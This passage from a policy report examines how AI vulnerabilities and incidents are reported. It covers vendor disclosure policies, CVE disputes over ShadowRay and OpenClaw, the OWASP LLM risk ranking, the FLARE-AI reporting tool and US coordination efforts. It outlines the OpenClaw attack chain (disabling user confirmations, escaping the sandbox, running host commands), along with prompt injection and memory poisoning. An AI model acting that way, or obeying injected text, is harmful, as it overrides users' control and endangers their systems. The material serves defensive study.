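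A researcher whose finding doesn't qualify for a CVE identifier can still report it to the supplier, if the supplier accepts such reports. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for disclosure policies from 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists by the research firm Gartner. They checked the vendors' websites and bug bounty platforms (which pay researchers for reports), and used search engines. They found no policy for 96 vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

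In the policies that dealt with AI, model extraction (copying a model without permission) was in scope 90% of the time and prompt injection 71%, but jailbreaking was in scope only 27% of the time and hallucination 17%. Suppliers therefore tend to accept and exclude roughly the same flaws as NVIDIA, and a researcher who reports a jailbreak may get no CVE identifier and find no supplier willing to discuss it. Piao and colleagues classed 46 vendors as proactive, 115 as silent on AI reports and 103 as restrictive because they rejected such reports or had no reporting channel at all.

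The researchers then compared the policies with AIID. They took 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 and kept the 320 they could link to 47 of the vendors. Most of these incidents concerned content safety, whereas the policies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. Some of this mismatch comes from AIID's reliance on the press, because a journalist can see an offensive answer but is unlikely to notice a stolen model. Even so, vendors' disclosure policies tend to exclude many of the harms that reach the public.

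### ShadowRay and OpenClaw

A CVE identifier doesn't help much if nobody acts on it. The missing authorisation check behind ShadowRay had one, but the dispute over whether it was a vulnerability kept it out of security scans. Ray's developer, Anyscale, considered the missing check a design choice because Ray was meant to run only inside a tightly controlled network, but many users had put Ray on the open internet.

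The CVE Board was still debating how to handle disputed records at its meeting on 1 October 2025. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make final rulings. Others preferred the current policy of giving both sides' views in the record and letting users decide. ShadowRay is a good argument against the current policy, since users can't weigh two views in a record that their scanner never shows them. A proposed vote on identifiers for insecure default settings was also on the Board's list of future topics in June 2024, and it was still there in January 2025.

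ATLAS case studies describe what attackers did, so ATLAS could record ShadowRay without settling that dispute. The entry's description of the attack was useful to anyone running Ray, but a case study doesn't trigger an alert in a company's patching software.

The two kinds of record for OpenClaw appeared within days of each other in 2026. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), which MITRE assigned and published on 1 February, covers versions before 2026.1.29, so an administrator could tell from it which version to install. The affected versions took a connection address from a link, connected to it without asking the user and sent an access token. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and two days after publication CISA added a note that a proof of concept existed.

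The ATLAS investigation followed on 9 February and traced what happened after the user clicked the link. The researchers could change the agent's configuration, turn off user confirmation requests, break out of the restricted environment and run commands on the host machine. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, says the investigation aimed to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. For three of the techniques (the malicious link, the changed configuration and the escape to the host), MITRE listed mitigations as "still under investigation". So OpenClaw users already had a fix for this vulnerability, but ATLAS had no general defence that developers of similar agents could copy.

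MITRE named a CVE identifier for only one of its four OpenClaw cases. The other three may have had identifiers that MITRE didn't mention, but they are the kind of problem that CVE handles least well. MITRE suggested that the most dangerous exploits of agents like OpenClaw may involve abuses of trust, configuration and autonomy as well as low-level bugs. The case in which control interfaces were exposed on the internet is similar to ShadowRay.

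### Bugs that AI finds

CVE is now under strain from software bugs found by AI, most of which are ordinary vulnerabilities in ordinary products rather than flaws in AI. The programme published 48,171 entries in 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported a forecast of 70,135 for 2026. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 by August, Cybersecurity Dive found, and CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time. Many reports are duplicates or wrong. According to its minutes for 29 October 2025, the CVE Board had already referred this problem to the AI Working Group. In summer 2026 the programme gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status so that they could assign identifiers to some of the vulnerabilities their models find. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*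 runs for an initial six months and requires reproducible evidence and human checking. If a product's supplier is a CNA, the companies must leave the product to that supplier. Otherwise they must contact the supplier and may publish after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. They also must not assign an identifier if untrusted users could reach the bug only in an installation that the supplier doesn't support. Read literally, that rule would have excluded the vulnerability behind ShadowRay.

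## Do these efforts agree with each other and work together?

Developers who build software on language models use the OWASP list to decide which security risks to deal with first. The list doesn't require anyone to settle which product is at fault, which is the hardest question in CVE. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in early August, with an explanation, attack scenarios and mitigations for each risk.

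| Rank | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text that the model reads changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private or secret data |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The application does damage because it has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software component from elsewhere brings in a problem |
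| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the training data or the model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Unlimited queries let users run up costs, slow the service or copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | The model's output is false but credible, and people or software act on it |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The application reveals instructions or other text that users should not see |
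| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the numerical index that an application searches for relevant text |
| 10 | Improper output handling | The application passes the model's output to other software without checking it |

OWASP kept all ten risks from its 2025 list but changed the order. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

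### How OWASP ranked the risks

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) describes how OWASP arrived at this order. Lambros and Wilson both help lead the list, but their paper is not an official OWASP release. About 29 practitioners scored each risk for importance, and their scores counted for 75% of the ranking. Public records of AI problems counted for the other 25%. OWASP credits hundreds of experts with developing the guide as a whole, but the ranking depends mainly on those 29 or so practitioners.

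The practitioners scored 20 candidates: the ten existing risks, six new ones, and four narrower risks that the working group had merged into the existing ten. The working group kept all six new candidates off the published list, so the formula determined only the order of the ten risks. The records were too patchy to show how often data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption occur, so their positions came from the vote alone, which moved unbounded consumption up four places.

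Lambros and Wilson favour the vote because public records miss a lot, and new threats have had little time to appear in them. They accept that recent news and last year's list may influence voters.

### Do the experts and the records agree?

Lambros and Wilson then compared the vote with the records. They collected 7,714 records and used three language models to assign each one to a risk or mark it out of scope, which produced labels for 6,639. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from -0.16 to 0.57. The agreement looks weak, but the data are compatible with anything from none to a moderate amount.

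These were the five largest disagreements, with ranks out of 20 and 90% intervals in brackets:

| Candidate risk | Rank by vote | Rank by records | Place on the published list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) | 1 |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) | 7 |
| Persistent memory poisoning | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) | Not listed |
| Exploitation of tool interfaces | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) | Not listed |
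| Weaponised use of language models | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) | Not listed |

Misinformation made the list after coming 13th in the vote, but persistent memory poisoning, which came fourth, did not. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information in what an AI agent remembers between sessions. Lambros and Wilson think memory poisoning and attacks on tool interfaces are too new to have many public records.

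OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, says prompt injection is scarce in the data because developers fight it so hard that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The choice of sources may also explain the scarcity. About 95% of the labelled records came from three vulnerability databases: CVE, GitHub's security advisories and OSV, which covers open-source software. Many prompt injections don't qualify for a CVE identifier, so they would be scarce in this data even if attacks were common. The paper calls all the records incidents, but most of them describe vulnerabilities that may never have been exploited. The study therefore largely compares practitioners' worries with published vulnerabilities.

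The other 342 labelled records came from AIAAIC, a public database of AI harms. Lambros and Wilson attribute misinformation's high rank to the many deepfakes and disinformation campaigns in AIAAIC. They suggest that practitioners ranked misinformation low partly because such harms often involve no vulnerability in a language model. But AIAAIC can't account for all the records of this kind. Lambros and Wilson count 863 cases of weaponised use, more than twice the number of labelled AIAAIC records, and they also attribute these largely to deepfakes and disinformation.

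Some of the labels are also unreliable. The classifier was right 93% of the time when it labelled a record as prompt injection, but only 13% of the time when it labelled one as a vector and embedding weakness. Lambros and Wilson corrected for such errors with a statistical model, but they had measured this accuracy only on the security records and had to make an assumption about it for AIAAIC's records. Some categories also overlap. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits three of the 20 candidate categories, and human reviewers struggled with such cases too. When Lambros and Wilson applied the same categories to 46 incidents that another OWASP team had collected, only 26% of the labels matched.

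A further 2,394 records, or 36% of those labelled, fit none of the 20 categories. They include cases of biased hiring tools and of facial recognition misidentifying people. These harms do not come from vulnerabilities in language models.

In Lambros and Wilson's check, four language models relabelled a sample of records, and none beat the original classifier. The original classifier's ordering of the risks also correlated closely (0.918) with an ordering based on 1,200 records that a human reviewer had judged. So a different classifier probably wouldn't have changed the order of risks in the records much. Lambros and Wilson call the expert ranking "robust", but the check didn't use the experts' votes, so it can't show that the experts were right.

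Some details of the check are also puzzling. Three of the four challengers appear to be the models that originally labelled the records. The paper also describes the original classifier as never choosing "out of scope", which is hard to reconcile with the 2,394 records in that category.

For a developer, the rough groups matter more than the exact positions. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure are clearly at the top, though a simpler way of combining the vote and the records puts disclosure first. The next three risks form a middle group. The analysis couldn't separate the last four, so a developer has little reason to treat the seventh risk as more urgent than the tenth.

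The study used no records from AIID, AVID or ATLAS, so it doesn't show whether OWASP's ranking fits what those collections contain. MITRE could help test OWASP's explanation for prompt injection by publishing how many of its confidential reports involve each technique.

### Shared categories and shared reports

OWASP maps its risks to ATLAS techniques, CWE weaknesses and guidance from NIST. The mapping makes the collections easier to use together, but it doesn't transfer reports between them. If a company reports a prompt injection attack to MITRE, the mapping does not alert AIID, AVID or the supplier of the affected model.

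Exchanging reports is much harder. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects their models too. Researchers had asked Longpre and colleagues where to report flaws that affected several developers. The answer was often to fill in several forms, each with different questions. A researcher who stops after the first form may leave the other companies unaware of the flaw.

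FLARE-AI, the open-source tool that Longpre and colleagues built in response, lets a person write one report and send it to several recipients. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the tool directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and ends the submission, because possessing such material can be illegal, even as evidence. The other two answers determine which questions come next, so someone reporting an accidental failure can skip the questions about attackers. Only six fields are required, but a detailed report can use up to 30.

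The tool then produces a file that other software can read. The reporter can just download it, or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. If the report names a particular model, FLARE-AI suggests the relevant recipients. It sends reports through the recipients' software interfaces or official email addresses. It does not store reports centrally, which avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

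MITRE and AIID helped develop FLARE-AI. Sean McGregor of AIID co-wrote the paper, and a MITRE expert was among the 49 people consulted. Longpre and colleagues write that several partners have made "commitments" to connect to the tool, which does not mean they already accept its reports. There appears to be no public list of recipients that do. An email to an official address may arrive even if no one there has agreed to process it.

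Sending FLARE-AI reports to MITRE would be particularly awkward, because MITRE's form requires more answers and, unlike FLARE-AI's, doesn't allow anonymity. Software can convert FLARE-AI's format, JSON-LD, into MITRE's STIX, but it can't supply missing answers or sign MITRE's data sharing agreement, so MITRE would presumably still have to contact the reporter. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some recipients will need to follow up in this way.

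FLARE-AI borrows its categories of flaws from OWASP and its categories of harm from AIAAIC. Familiar categories should make reports easier to compare, but reporters may run into the same ambiguities as Lambros and Wilson. Their classifier often confused prompt injection with hidden context exposure, since attackers may expose an application's hidden instructions to write a better injection.

Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had found, and their feedback led to improvements such as adding "unknown" as an answer. Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effect on reporting rates to future research, so nobody yet knows whether a shared form leads people to report more flaws or gets flaws fixed sooner.

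### Industry and government channels

Companies are also adding their own channels for sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has one for vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. Of those four, only Microsoft also backed the Center's Secure AI project, so companies that build the largest models and companies that deploy them are mostly sharing information in different places. In August 2026 an NVIDIA-led group announced plans for another channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

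Legal duties to report may make it harder to connect these channels. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes voluntary sharing among peers from formally notifying a regulator, and warns against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger these duties. A company might share less if it thought warning its peers would count as notifying the government.

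The US government has tried several times to coordinate these efforts. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for companies to voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The playbook relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share such information. Congress let the law lapse in September 2025, which Threat Beat's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026) criticized. Congress later revived it, but it was nearing expiry again in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

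The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a more permanent body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Similar centres already let companies in sectors such as water and finance exchange security information. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the plan "a pre-decisional memo" and said he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He also wanted to avoid duplicating private efforts. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the IT sector's centre, had already argued for using existing organisations. The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened since.

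The US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July 2026. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* compared the plan for it with the AI-ISAC, but the two would deal with different problems. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) explains that AI developers and operators of essential services use Gold Eagle to share software vulnerabilities that AI has found. A company whose chatbot leaked data after a prompt injection would need somewhere else to report the leak.

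CISA's role in future coordination is also uncertain. The White House has a new AI task force, but Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA was still missing from public discussion of it in November. This is awkward for the other efforts because CISA oversees the CVE programme and wrote the playbook.

### NIST's two workstreams

The Action Plan also directed NIST to bring AI into incident response standards. NIST invited speakers from AIID, MITRE and the Frontier Model Forum to its May 2026 workshop, along with Lambros from the OWASP list. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented there, proposed two categories of incident. "AI under attack" covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, such as prompt injection and data poisoning. "Misuse or malfunction" covers other harm from AI, such as a criminal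 using a model to help make a bioweapon, or a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions. NIST plans a separate workstream for each.

There are practical reasons for this split. NIST can extend its existing guidance on cyberattacks to cover attacks on AI. A team responding to a stolen model also needs different skills from one responding to a chatbot that encourages self-harm. But the split still largely keeps security records, such as CVE's, separate from AIID's records of harm. MITRE's channel partly connects the two because it accepts reports of accidents as well as attacks.

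Some incidents are hard to classify. NIST's slides list model theft as an attack but training an uncensored model on another model's outputs as misuse, although both can involve copying a model without permission. Tay would probably count only as an attack, because NIST's second category excludes harm that results from a security compromise. Guidance on attacks might then not cover the harm to the people the chatbot insulted. FLARE-AI handles such cases better because a reporter can say both that a flaw has caused harm and that someone could use it maliciously.

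The misuse and malfunction workstream will also concentrate on national security and public safety, while AIID accepts reports of many smaller harms. If a biased hiring tool rejects qualified applicants, AIID can record that as an incident. But NIST's guidance might not cover it, because nobody has attacked the tool and it doesn't threaten national security or public safety.
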